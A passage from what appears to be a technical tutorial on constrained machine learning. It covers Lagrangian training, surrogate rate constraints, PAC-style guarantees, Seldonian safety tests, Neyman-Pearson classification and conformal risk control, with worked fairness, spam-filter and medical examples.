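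A user can combine a penalty with a constraint. An employer who will tolerate a gap of 0.1 would presumably still prefer a smaller one, so one of Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithms adds a penalty on the gap to the squared error, while a separate constraint caps the gap. A badly chosen penalty coefficient then affects how good the fitted line is, but does not remove the cap.

One can also treat accuracy and the gap as two objectives instead of choosing a coefficient. Multi-objective methods look for the Pareto frontier, the set of solutions for which no objective can improve without another getting worse. In the résumé example, the frontier contains every slope from 2/3 to 1, and each slope corresponds to a coefficient between 0 and 1. As Thomas and colleagues point out, the employer still has to pick one, which amounts to choosing λ. Methods that search by varying the weights also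 miss the points where the frontier bulges outward, as in the cosine problem. A method that solves the constrained problem repeatedly, with a different limit each time, can reach them.

Seeing the frontier does help with the decision, because it shows how much accuracy is lost under each limit. Whether fairer predictions are worth that loss is a question about hiring that can't be settled by any optimisation method.

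## How is a model trained to meet a constraint?

Once the employer has set a limit of 0.1 on the gap, a program has to find the most accurate line that meets it. A little algebra was enough for the résumé line because the gap depended only on the slope, but nobody can do that algebra for a network with millions of weights. Deep learning usually uses the Lagrangian method, which works like a penalty whose coefficient the program changes during training.

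### Adjusting the multiplier

The method starts from a function called the Lagrangian. For the employer it is

L(θ, λ) = mean squared error + λ(|d| − 0.1)

The bracket is the constraint function g, the amount by which the gap exceeds the limit. The task is to find

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of L(θ, λ)

This means choosing the slope θ that gives the smallest L when λ is set, for each θ, to make L as large as possible. If a line's gap is over 0.1, the bracket is positive, so L grows without limit as λ increases. If the gap is under 0.1, the bracket is negative, so L is largest at λ = 0, where it equals the squared error. The chosen line is therefore the most accurate of those that meet the limit.

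A program cannot try every λ, so it alternates between two steps. It improves the line for the current λ, then changes λ by the bracket times a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(|d| − 0.1))

The multiplier grows while the line violates the constraint and shrinks when there is slack. Here are the first six rounds for the résumé line with a step size of 2, starting from a multiplier of zero and finding the best slope each time:

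| Round | Multiplier λ | Slope θ | Gap | Gap minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | +0.567 |
| 2 | 1.133 | 1.000 | 0 | −0.100 |
| 3 | 0.933 | 0.978 | 0.044 | −0.056 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.941 | 0.119 | +0.019 |
| 5 | 0.859 | 0.953 | 0.094 | −0.006 |
| 6 | 0.847 | 0.949 | 0.102 | +0.002 |

The first round gives the ordinary least-squares line. Its gap is 0.567 over the limit, so the multiplier rises by twice that, to 1.133. This increase is too large because it closes the gap completely and wastes accuracy. The multiplier then falls by 0.2, then by 0.111, and by the sixth round it is close to 0.85, the value the algebra gave, which the employer did not need to know in advance.

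With a step size of 1, the multiplier climbs to 0.85 without overshooting. With a step size of 3, it ends up alternating between 0.8 and 0.9 indefinitely, and the gap alternates between 0.133 and 0.067. The two gaps average exactly 0.1, but every second line breaks the limit.

For a large network, finding the best model for each new multiplier would take a full training run per round, so programs usually take one small step in the weights, then one in the multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues found that this added about 5% to the running time of their 400-point classifier and under 2% to that of their digit network, compared with a fixed penalty. They also point out that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the model cannot meet the limit. For smaller models they suggest solvers such as sequential quadratic programming, which replaces the problem at each step with a simpler one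 that has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It typically needs far fewer steps, but each step requires too much computation for a large network.

The multiplier can change greatly during training. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise objects in small photographs. After ordinary training, it was 85.4% accurate, but an attack that changed each pixel by at most 1% of its range reduced this to below 15%. They therefore limited the network's loss on attacked images. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5, so the constraint mattered most at the start. The resulting network was much more robust than the ordinary one, and more accurate on unaltered images than a network trained only on attacked ones.

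Training this way took two to five times as many passes through the data as training on attacked images alone. Chamon and colleagues chose their limits by trial and error, because they wanted particular levels of accuracy but the limits applied to the loss.

### Why the multiplier swings, and how to damp it

The multiplier is a running total of past violations. It is at its peak when the gap falls to the limit, so it pushes the gap well below the limit before it shrinks. Similarly, a cruise control that used only the accumulated error in speed would still be pressing hard on the accelerator when the car reached the right speed.

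A smaller step size stops the swings in the résumé problem, but it is not enough for the cosine problem with a limit of 0.5 on sin x. With the correct multiplier, the function being minimised peaks at the answer, π/6, so the slightest error sends x downhill away from it. When Ramirez and colleagues used plain updates, x either circled the answer or got stuck at one end of the range.

Their remedy was proportional-integral (PI) control, which makes the weight on the constraint depend on the present violation as well as the accumulated ones:

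weight = accumulated violations × η + present violation × κ

If x drifts above π/6, the current violation becomes positive and the weight rises immediately, which pushes x back. If x drifts below π/6, the weight falls. With κ set to 12, x and the multiplier both settled at their correct values.

The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from around 1970, is equivalent. It adds a term to the Lagrangian that grows with the square of the violation, which in the cosine problem is

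(κ/2)(sin x − 0.5)²

This term is zero at π/6 and positive on either side. Any κ above about 1.54 turns the top of the arch at π/6 into a dip, so a program that starts nearby and moves downhill will stop there.

*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) compared the ordinary and augmented methods on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The constraints limited how much predictions could change, on average, when someone altered the recorded race or gender. With the same settings, the augmented method had much smoother multipliers. Its final model was slightly more accurate and stayed closer to the limits, and altering the gender changed only 1.5% of its predictions.

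κ is one more setting to tune. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, object that tuning it is prone to ill-conditioning. When κ is very large, the function is shaped like a valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor. Steps small enough to avoid overshooting on the sides make almost no progress along the floor.

### Rates have no useful slope

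Gradient training computes how a small change in each weight would alter the Lagrangian, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. This fails for many of the limits people want to set on classifiers.

Suppose a spam filter gives each email a score and junks those that score above zero. Of 1,000 genuine emails in the training data, three score above zero, so the false positive rate is 0.3%. A tiny change in the weights moves every score slightly, but usually no email crosses zero and the rate stays the same. Occasionally one does cross, and the rate jumps by a tenth of a percentage point. The slope of the rate is therefore zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Because the multiplier is applied to a slope of zero, it has no effect on the weights, even if it grows to 1,000.

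Ramirez and colleagues avoided this in their 400-point experiment by limiting the average probability of class 0, which changes smoothly, instead of the share of points labelled class 0. The two can be very different. For example, if a classifier gives every point a 70% probability of class 0, the average is 70%, but all the points are labelled class 0.

Another option is to replace the staircase with a smooth or sloping function called a surrogate. A common surrogate, the hinge, counts each genuine email as max(0, 1 + score) mistakes, so an email with a score of 9 counts as ten mistakes. If the limit is 0.1%, a filter that junks only this email out of 1,000 genuine ones meets it, but the surrogate rate is at least 1%. The multiplier would therefore keep growing, and the filter would lose accuracy unnecessarily.

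*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) instead turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones with weighted examples. Suppose there are 600 genuine emails and 400 junk ones. Each mistake adds 1/1,000 to the filter's overall error rate, and each genuine email sent to the junk folder also adds 1/600 to its false positive rate. If the multiplier is 3, junking a genuine email adds 1/1,000 + 3/600, or 6/1,000, to the Lagrangian, while missing a junk email adds 1/1,000. Minimising the Lagrangian therefore means training an ordinary classifier with six times the weight on genuine emails. Many standard programs accept such weights. The method then adjusts the multiplier using the actual false positive rate and trains again, so it doesn't need the slope of that rate.

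In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2019), Cotter and colleagues kept gradient training but used two versions of each constraint. They updated the weights using the surrogate, which has a slope, and the multiplier using the true count. In the example with the hinge, the multiplier stops growing once the real rate falls to 0.1%, whatever the surrogate rate is. People call this a two-player method because the updates to the weights and the multiplier are like moves by two players with different scores.

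The method can handle any requirement that a user can write as a rate, including many unrelated to fairness. For the spam filter, these rates include recall, the share of spam it catches, and coverage, the share of all email it marks as spam. Another is churn, the share of emails on which a new filter disagrees with the old one. A company may want to limit churn so that an update does not surprise its customers.

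The guarantees for both methods apply to a randomised classifier, which picks one of several ordinary classifiers at random for each case, much as the delivery robot mixed its two routes. Boero and colleagues note that this means storing and running several models. Szepesvári's objection that random decisions are hard to justify applies here too.

Rahimi and colleagues argue that a better surrogate would not solve the problem. Researchers have well-developed theory on when minimising a surrogate also minimises the real error rate. Rahimi and colleagues say that no general counterpart exists for constraints, so a model that satisfies the surrogate constraint may break the real one or be needlessly conservative.

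### What theory guarantees

A program sees only a sample, so learning theorists have a standard of success that allows for bad luck and small errors. They call a method probably approximately correct, or PAC, if enough data make it very likely to come close to the best possible value of the objective. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extended this to constraints. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A method meets their definition, PACC, if for every such choice there is a number of examples that is enough for it to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a solution with two properties:

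- its objective is within ε of the best that any solution can achieve while meeting the constraints
- each constrained average exceeds its limit by at most ε

The second property is weaker than the guarantee of a Seldonian algorithm, which allows no excess beyond the limit. With a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points, a spam filter with a limit of 0.1% could junk 0.15% of genuine emails and still count as a success. The number of examples needed is proportional to

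(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures how varied the permitted solutions are. Halving the tolerance therefore takes four times as much data. The same formula holds for learning without constraints, and Chamon and Ribeiro concluded that constrained learning is no harder in this respect. They also claimed that the obvious method works, which is to find the most accurate solution that meets the limits on the training data.

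A year later, the two of them and two colleagues showed that the second claim was too strong. Suppose the limit is 5% and the best classifier has a true rate of exactly 5%. Its rate in a sample will be above 5% about half the time, however large the sample, and the program will then reject it for a classifier that may be much worse. Chamon and colleagues constructed a case with two constraints in which the sample rules out the best solution with probability 1, and the solution the program chooses has twice the loss. Later theorems exclude such cases by assuming that some model meets every limit by some margin.

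The obvious method is also hard to carry out for a neural network, so the practical theory is about the Lagrangian. This theory compares a primal value with a dual value. The primal value is the best objective value that any solution can reach within the limits. The dual value comes from minimising the Lagrangian for each fixed λ and then choosing the λ that makes this minimum largest. It is never above the primal value, and the difference between them is the duality gap.

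Unlike the résumé problem, the cosine problem has a large duality gap. For a fixed λ, the minimum of cos x + λ(sin x − 0.5) is always at one end of the range, so it is the smaller of 1 − λ/2 and λ/2. This minimum is largest at λ = 1, which gives a dual value of 0.5. The best permitted value of cos x is about 0.87, so the duality gap is about 0.37. A coin toss between x = 0 and x = π/2 would achieve the dual value, since sin x and cos x would both average 0.5, but the program can only do this if it is allowed to mix solutions.

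A flexible enough model can combine two solutions without choosing between them at random, by treating some inputs as one solution would and the rest as the other would, in any proportion. For classification, Chamon and colleagues prove that there is then no duality gap, even if the losses are not convex, as long as no exact input has a positive probability of occurring. Measurements such as temperature can satisfy that condition, but a table of yes-or-no answers cannot, because many people give identical answers.

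Real networks are less flexible than this ideal and learn from samples. With high probability, the difference between the primal value and the dual value computed from the sample is at most

(1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ)

Here ν is how far the network falls short of the ideal model, M is how sharply the losses respond to changes in the output, ζ is the sampling error and Δ is an upper limit on the sum of the multipliers. More data reduces ζ but not ν. Researchers call a method near-PACC if its objective has a remaining error of this kind. The constraints have a better guarantee, because at the best multipliers some solution exceeds each limit by at most ζ.

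The bound on the objective can be useless in practice. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the best available model meets the limits with only 0.01 to spare, Δ can be as large as 100. A sampling error of 0.01 then gives a bound of about 1, which any model satisfies. Chamon and Ribeiro acknowledge that estimates of the multipliers' size often lead to uninformative bounds.

A bigger difficulty is that the program may return a different solution from the one in the theorem. At λ = 1 in the cosine problem, x = 0 and x = π/2 tie, but only x = 0 meets the limit. Chamon and colleagues state that their result for the final round covers the value of the Lagrangian and does not show that the final model meets the constraints, even approximately. They can guarantee the constraints only for a model drawn at random from all the rounds, much like the two alternating résumé lines whose average gap was 0.1.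 Even this guarantee assumes that the program nearly minimises the Lagrangian in every round, whereas real training takes small alternating steps.

Work since 2025 has tried to close both gaps. Boero and colleagues prove that the augmented Lagrangian achieves PACC with no permanent error, and that its successive models approach the constrained optimum without any random draw. Their proof relies on demanding assumptions. The losses and the network must have second derivatives, which rules out the popular ReLU networks because their response has sharp corners. Two further conditions must hold at the optimum, where nobody can check them beforehand. The program must also still come close to the true minimum in each round.

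Rahimi and colleagues use the ordinary Lagrangian without assuming convexity. They study kernel models, which predict from weighted sums of similarities to known examples, and let the models become more complex as data accumulate. With enough data, the error in the optimal value disappears. Whether the returned model meets the constraints depends on what they call the closure-realization gap. This gap is a property of the problem, not the algorithm, and is zero if the dual value changes smoothly with λ around its peak. In the cosine problem, the peak is a sharp corner where two very different solutions tie.

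They also prove that for models this flexible, no fixed number of examples is enough for every population, so the number needed depends on the population. They argue the same is true of the earlier theorems, because the room to spare under the limits also depends on the population. A user who does not know the population therefore cannot use these theorems to work out how much data to collect. None of these results can certify a particular trained network, so a separate test on held-out data is still necessary.

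### A limit for every example

A model can meet a limit on average and still do very badly in a few cases, so some researchers impose the limit on each training example, with a separate multiplier for each.

Chamon and Ribeiro applied a constraint to a network that predicted which American adults in a dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. Without the constraint, switching the recorded gender changed about 8% of a small network's predictions on the test set. They then required each person's predicted probabilities to stay nearly the same when the gender changed, and the new network gave the same prediction for over 99% of the test set. They acknowledge that hiding gender from the network would also make it insensitive to gender, but constrained training also produces multipliers, and a large multiplier means the constraint was hard to satisfy for that person. The fifth of people with the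 largest multipliers included noticeably more non-white people, married people and people born outside the United States.

Stricter limits are harder to meet, even in training. Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and also to redraw each image with an error of at most 0.01. They penalised only the excess over the limit and raised the coefficient after each of 250 passes through the data. With a rise of 1% each time, it ended about 12 times as large as it began. They compared this growing penalty with fixed penalties on the whole drawing error:

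| Penalty | Training images within limit | Test images within limit | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 16.8% | 18.0% | 97.7% |
| Fixed at 100 | 68.5% | 68.6% | 97.1% |
| Fixed at 1,000 | 85.2% | 82.5% | 95.5% |
| Growing from 10 | 51.9% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Growing from 100 | 77.7% | 73.8% | 96.5% |
| Growing from 200 | 80.7% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Growing from 1,000 | 84.4% | 74.3% | 94.9% |

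The growing penalty was less sensitive to the starting coefficient, the advantage Lanzillotta and colleagues emphasise. It also produced fewer very large drawing errors when they compared the best version of each method. But the fixed penalty of 1,000 kept the most test images within the limit, and it was more accurate than the growing penalty that started from 1,000. No version came close to meeting the constraint on every image. The growing penalties with the best training results also did up to ten percentage points worse on new images, so enforcing a limit on every training example does not guarantee that the model will meet it on future ones.

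Their convergence proof also does not cover the penalty used in the experiments. The proof is for a penalty on the square of the excess, but that version was less stable in early tests and left small violations on many images, so the experiments penalize the excess itself.

### Limits built into the model

Some limits can be built into a model's design, so that the model meets them on every input, even before training.

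Projection enforces a constraint during training by moving the solution to the nearest permitted one after each step. In the employer's case, the slope must be between 0.95 and 1.05, so if a step leaves it at 0.90, the program resets it to 0.95. Projection suits limits on the size of weights or on a controller's gains, but Chamon and Ribeiro note that there is typically no straightforward way to project onto the set of fair classifiers.

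An output layer can restrict what the model produces, whatever its weights are. Suppose an insulin dose must never exceed 10 units. If the network computes a number z and the last layer turns it into 10/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the dose is always between 0 and 10. This holds even if future patients are different from past ones. But the layer can enforce only what a program can check from the input and the output. It cannot limit how often the doses cause low blood sugar, because that depends on how patients' bodies respond. Nor can it limit a tumour classifier's false negative rate, which depends on diagnoses that aren't yet known.

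A monotonic model's prediction never falls as a chosen input rises. A lender may want this so that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. In a linear model, the weight on income must be zero or more. A network is monotonic in income if no weight between income and the output is negative and no unit's response falls as its input rises. The rule governs how the model treats each person, whatever the effect on average outcomes. It compares two applicants who differ only in income, so it does not limit error rates or differences between groups. The least-squares résumé line is monotonic, since a better score always raises the prediction, but it still has a gap of 0.67.

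Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar predictions. One way to write this is that two people's predictions may differ by at most K times the difference between their inputs. Someone has to decide which inputs count and how to measure the difference, and most of the ethical disagreement is about these choices. For a line, K is the size of the slope. For a network, a value of K that is certain to hold can be found by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a difference, though this value is often far larger than necessary.

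Such a rule can conflict with a limit on groups. If the employer caps the slope at 0.8 so that small differences between résumés do not matter too much, the gap between groups A and B is at least 0.4, but a gap of 0.1 needs a slope of at least 0.95. No line satisfies both limits, so no training method can find one.

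## What can be promised about data the learner has not seen?

A model that meets a constraint on its training data can still break it on new data, because a sample never matches its population exactly. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, measured how often this happens in a simulated population, where they could calculate each classifier's true error rate. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and, for each dataset, chose the lowest threshold that kept the false alarm rate in that dataset at or below 5%. About half of the resulting classifiers had a false alarm rate above 5% in the population.

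This is to be expected because the program lowers the threshold until the observed rate is just within the limit, so the true rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better. Larger datasets would bring the true rates closer to 5%, but about half would still be too high. To fail less often, the program has to leave a margin, whose size depends on how much risk of failure the user accepts.

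### A requirement on the algorithm

Thomas and colleagues write the requirement for a Seldonian algorithm as

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the dataset, a is the algorithm, a(D) is the solution it returns and g is the constraint function. The user chooses the failure probability δ. If δ is 5% and many users each draw their own dataset from the same population and run the algorithm, at most about 5% of them should get a solution that breaks the constraint.

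The dataset is the only random quantity in this formula, so the requirement applies to the algorithm, which must produce acceptable spam filters from 95% of datasets. It makes no sense to require a 95% probability that a particular filter is acceptable, because once the filter exists, its true false positive rate is either within the limit or not.

δ limits the chance of learning a model that breaks the user's requirement, not the share of bad decisions the model makes. Suppose a user allows a spam filter to junk at most 0.1% of genuine emails and sets δ to 5%. Training may then have up to a 5% chance of producing a filter that junks more than 0.1% of them, and the requirement does not limit how much more.

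δ limits how often the algorithm returns a bad solution across all datasets, including those for which it returns nothing. The chance that a returned solution is bad can be much higher. If an algorithm only ever proposes filters slightly over the limit, and its test wrongly approves 5% of them, it returns a filter for one dataset in 20. Every filter it returns is bad, yet it satisfies the requirement for δ = 0.05. A user who receives a solution therefore still needs reason to think that the training method tends to produce good ones.

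### Selecting a candidate and testing it

Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithms have three steps. In the employer's case, the program first sets aside the data on 80% of past applicants for the safety test and keeps the rest for training.

Next, it uses the 20% to select a candidate, the most accurate line that it predicts will pass the test. It can make this prediction because the statistical test and the number of applicants it will use are known in advance. One version doubles the expected margin of error, since a line tuned to one sample usually does a little worse on another. During the search, a line that is predicted to fail gets a very poor score, which gets worse the further the line is from passing.

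Finally, the program uses the 80% to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's gap, a number calculated so that the true gap exceeds it with probability at most δ. If the bound is 0.1 or less, the program returns the line. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found (NSF).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that this works for an algorithm that trains language models. Suppose the algorithm returns a bad solution, meaning one for which g is above zero. The solution passed the test, so the upper bound on g was zero or less. The bound was therefore below the true value of g, which happens with probability at most δ. If the algorithm returns NSF, it has not returned a bad solution. Later researchers have written machine-checked proofs of such guarantees, according to the page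 for Seldonian ML's software package, the *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*.

The guarantee does not depend on how the program found the candidate. It holds even if the program picked a line at random instead of training a neural network with a Lagrange multiplier, although poor candidates lead to NSF more often. Unlike this guarantee, the convergence theorems for constrained training need assumptions that real networks may not meet.

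The proof requires that the candidate be chosen without using the test data. If the program used those applicants when choosing, it would favour lines that happen to do well on them. Thomas and colleagues consider an algorithm that checks every permitted solution against the same data and picks the best of those that pass. Its chance of returning a bad solution can be as high as δ times the number of solutions. With δ at 5%, 20 solutions are enough to make the guarantee worthless, and a straight line has far more possible slopes than that. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, warn that the same bias arises when someone estimates the risk of many policies and deploys the least cautious one that looks safe.

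### How many cases does a limit take?

One way to compute the upper bound is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any measurement with a known range:

upper bound = observed average + b√(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of test cases and b is the difference between the largest and smallest possible values. If each case counts as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, b is 1 and the observed average is the harm rate.

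Suppose the limit on the harm rate and δ are both 5%. A model that does no harm in the test still passes only if the second term is 0.05 or less, which requires at least 600 cases. With 1,000 cases the term is 0.039, so a model passes only if its observed harm rate is about 1.1% or less.

Hoeffding's inequality needs this much data because its margin is the same for rare harms and common ones. For harms that either happen or don't, an exact calculation is better. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no harm in m cases would be 0.95 multiplied by itself m times. This chance falls below 5% at m = 59, so 59 harmless cases are enough. For any limit α, the number is

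m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Halving the limit roughly doubles the number of cases required. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 cases, all of them harmless, or about 150 million with Hoeffding's inequality. Reducing δ, the failure probability, requires far fewer additional cases. With the limit at 5%, lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises the requirement from 59 cases to only 90.

Thomas and colleagues' other option is Student's t-test, which bases the margin on the spread of the data:

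upper bound = observed average + t × s/√m

where s is the standard deviation of the measurements and t is a number from a standard table, about 1.65 for large samples when δ is 5%. This bound is exact only if the average follows a bell curve. In large samples it nearly does, whatever the shape of the data. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption of this kind. Their defence is that strict bounds can demand an impractical amount of data, and that scientists routinely use t-tests even in high-risk medical research.

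The defence is good for measurements such as the employer's prediction errors. It is much weaker for rare harms, as one can see by working out how many harms each method would allow with the limit and δ both at 5%:

| Test cases | Hoeffding | Exact calculation | t-test | Chance that the t-test passes a model just over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | cannot pass | cannot pass | 0 | 36% |
| 100 | cannot pass | 1 | 2 | 12% |
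| 1,000 | 11 | 38 | 39 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 377 | 463 | 465 | 5.6% |

The last column should be no more than 5%. With 10,000 cases the t-test is nearly right, but with 20 it is seven times too lenient. If no harm occurs in the test, the spread of the data is zero, so the t-test's upper bound is also zero, and two harmless cases would be enough to pass a limit of one in a million.

Thomas and colleagues ask designers to state such assumptions clearly. They also say that nobody should relabel a quasi-Seldonian algorithm as Seldonian by declaring that it is only for problems where the assumption holds exactly. Chittepu and colleagues' proof assumes that the estimates of harm follow a bell curve, so by this standard their algorithm is quasi-Seldonian. They note that Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test if the estimates have a known range.

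All of these tests also reject some acceptable models. A model with a true harm rate of 1% is within a 5% limit, but it has a 45% chance of causing harm in at least one of 59 cases and so failing the exact test. A developer who wants to pass reliably needs more cases or a model far better than the limit requires.

Showing that a line's gap is small takes much more data than finding such a line, and the employer's 1,000 past applicants are too few to show it. The 800 in the safety test make about 400 pairs, each with one applicant from group A and one from group B. Thomas and colleagues' method estimates the gap by averaging the difference between the two prediction errors in each pair. For the line with a slope of 1, which has no gap, these differences have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The t-test margin is then about 0.14, which is more than the limit of 0.1, so even this line fails.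 The employer would need about 7,700 past applicants for the line to pass 95% of the time.

### Several constraints and repeated attempts

A user may have ten constraints and want a failure probability of 5% for all of them together. Boole's inequality states that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances, so ten separate guarantees at 5% could leave a 50% chance that at least one fails. A common remedy is to divide the allowed failure probability, δ, among the constraints. Thomas and colleagues split their limit on the size of the gap into two constraints, that the gap be no higher than 0.1 and no lower than −0.1, and give each half of δ. Dividing a δ of 5% among ten constraints raises the number of harmless cases needed to support each 5% limit on the rate of harm from 59 to 104.

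Dividing δ among the ten constraints is more cautious than necessary when a single candidate has to pass every test. A candidate that breaks one of the constraints can get through only by passing the test for that constraint, and the chance of that is at most 5%, so the overall failure probability is still at most 5% without the division. The employer's margin would then shrink to about 0.12, which is still too wide. Dividing δ is necessary if the user wants to publish all ten upper bounds and have them all be true at once.

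Extra constraints make NSF more likely. If an acceptable model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten tests, and the tests are independent, it has a 35% chance of passing them all.

Repeated attempts raise the risk of releasing an unsafe model. Suppose a developer trains up to five models, testing each one for safety, and releases the first that passes. If all five are slightly over the limit, each may have a 5% chance of passing, and the total chance of releasing a bad one can reach 25%. Using fresh test data for each attempt barely helps, because five independent 5% chances still give a total chance of about 23%.

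The developer can instead fix the number of attempts in advance and divide δ by it. For a 5% limit on harm, five attempts at 1% each require 90 harmless cases instead of 59. All five can use the same test data if the developer learns nothing from a failed test except that the model failed. If the developer looks at the cases where the model did harm and corrects them, the next model depends on the test data, and dividing δ by five no longer guarantees the limit. The proof offers no way to check whether this has happened, so somebody has to control access to the test data.

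### Capping one kind of error

Statisticians were working on a special case of this problem well before the Seldonian papers. In standard hypothesis testing, the user fixes the chance of a false alarm and then looks for the test that misses the fewest real effects. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson found the best such test for cases where the data's distribution is known both with and without the effect. In *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, Scott and Nowak (2005) studied the same problem for a classifier that has only examples to learn from.

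High overall accuracy can hide a high rate of one kind of error. *Neyman-Pearson Classification* gives the example of a tumour detector that misses half of all malignant tumours and raises a false alarm for 1% of benign ones. If one tumour in 1,000 is malignant, the detector is wrong only about 1% of the time.

A designer could weight missed tumours more heavily, but Scott and Nowak point out that such a weight, like a penalty's coefficient, can be hard to choose. A cap can be easier to choose. For a program that flags suspicious network activity, for instance, it can match the number of alerts that staff have time to investigate. Weighting errors also requires knowing how common each class is, and the proportions in training data are often misleading. For example, cancer patients make up a much larger share of the people seen at a cancer research centre than of the general population. The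 false alarm rate is calculated only from healthy patients, so a cap on it does not depend on how common cancer is.

Scott and Nowak explain that no classifier learned from data can have an absolute guarantee, because an unlucky sample can lead to arbitrarily poor performance. Their main bounds are PAC bounds, which guarantee with high probability that the false alarm rate will not exceed the cap by more than a small tolerance.

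Tong and colleagues removed the tolerance with what they call an umbrella algorithm, which works with any classifier that gives each case a score. For a spam filter, for example, it holds out half of the genuine emails, trains the filter on everything else, and scores the held-out emails. It then uses one of those scores as the threshold for junk. With 1,000 held-out emails and both the cap and δ at 5%, it uses the 962nd lowest score, which leaves 38 of the held-out emails above the threshold.

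The filter breaks the cap only if its threshold is below the score that exactly 5% of all genuine emails exceed. This requires at least 962 of the 1,000 held-out emails to fall below that same score. Each has a 95% chance of doing so, and the chance that 962 or more do is about 4.4%. Using the 961st score instead would raise that chance to about 6%, which is over δ.

The exact calculation in the safety test also allowed 38. Unlike the safety test, the umbrella algorithm uses the held-out data to choose the threshold as well as to check it. This is safe because raising the threshold never produces more false alarms, so the thresholds form a single ordered list and the formula accounts for the choice exactly. With at least 59 held-out emails, the algorithm always finds a threshold, so it never returns NSF.

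The method limits only one error rate. In a spam filter, it does not limit how much spam gets through, and a small sample can make that other error very high. Tong and colleagues applied the method to predictions of state-led mass killings, where they wanted to cap the share of killings the program would miss. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing. With 30 of those 60 held out, no threshold can guarantee a miss rate below about 7%, even with δ at 10%. Tong and colleagues suggest that a cap of 20% might be reasonable for a user who wants at most 40% false alarms.

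The guarantee assumes that labels are correct and that the cases within each class are independent and come from the same population as future ones. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) finds that the original algorithm sets needlessly high thresholds when some labels are wrong. The paper corrects for this and proves that the adjusted version still keeps the true rate under the cap with high probability. The original is still in use. For example, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply it to multidimensional arrays in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*.

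### Bounding the average

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a weaker guarantee that needs less data. Its method also adjusts a trained model with a single setting. In one example, a model estimates the probability that each pixel in an image of the gut belongs to a polyp, a growth that can become cancerous. The program marks every pixel whose probability is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off marks more pixels, so the share of the polyp that the program misses cannot increase.

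The user chooses a limit α on the average share missed. The program then takes n images with known answers, called calibration data, and picks the highest cut-off for which

(n × average share missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 is the loss on the next image if the program misses the whole polyp in it. If all n + 1 images come in random order, the next one is equally likely to be any of them. A cut-off that kept the average loss over all n + 1 within α would therefore also keep the expected loss on the next image within α. The loss on the next image is still unknown, so the calculation uses the largest possible value, which can only make the cut-off lower and the loss smaller.

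With 1,000 calibration cases, a limit of 5% and a harm that either happens or doesn't, this rule allows up to 49 harms, compared with 38 for the umbrella algorithm and 11 for Hoeffding's inequality. It needs at least 19 calibration cases, while the umbrella algorithm needs 59.

The method needs less data because it controls the average harm rate over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. If half of those sets led to a 3% harm rate and half to 7%, the average would be 5%, and a guarantee of at most 5% would hold. Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated the polyp experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data and a limit of 10%. The average share missed was 9.87%, within the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits were over 10%, although some of the variation between splits comes from measuring the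 result on only 781 images.

Whether a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets is good enough depends on the use. A manufacturer that calibrates thousands of devices separately may care mostly about the average over all of them. A hospital that calibrates one classifier and uses it for years relies on a single draw of calibration data, so a guarantee that holds with 95% probability for that draw is worth the extra data it requires.

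The method also requires that the loss never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The share of marked pixels that are healthy doesn't meet this condition, because marking more pixels can raise or lower it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the user chose. To fix this, they replace the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but it is useful only if the original loss nearly met the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives guarantees from stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one case has little effect on the setting chosen. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also provides guarantees for finite samples.

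The safety test has no such condition because it does not need a setting to adjust. It can handle the gap between two groups, a policy's effect on blood sugar, or any other quantity for which someone can compute a valid upper bound, but it may leave the user with no model.

### When is it safe to return nothing?

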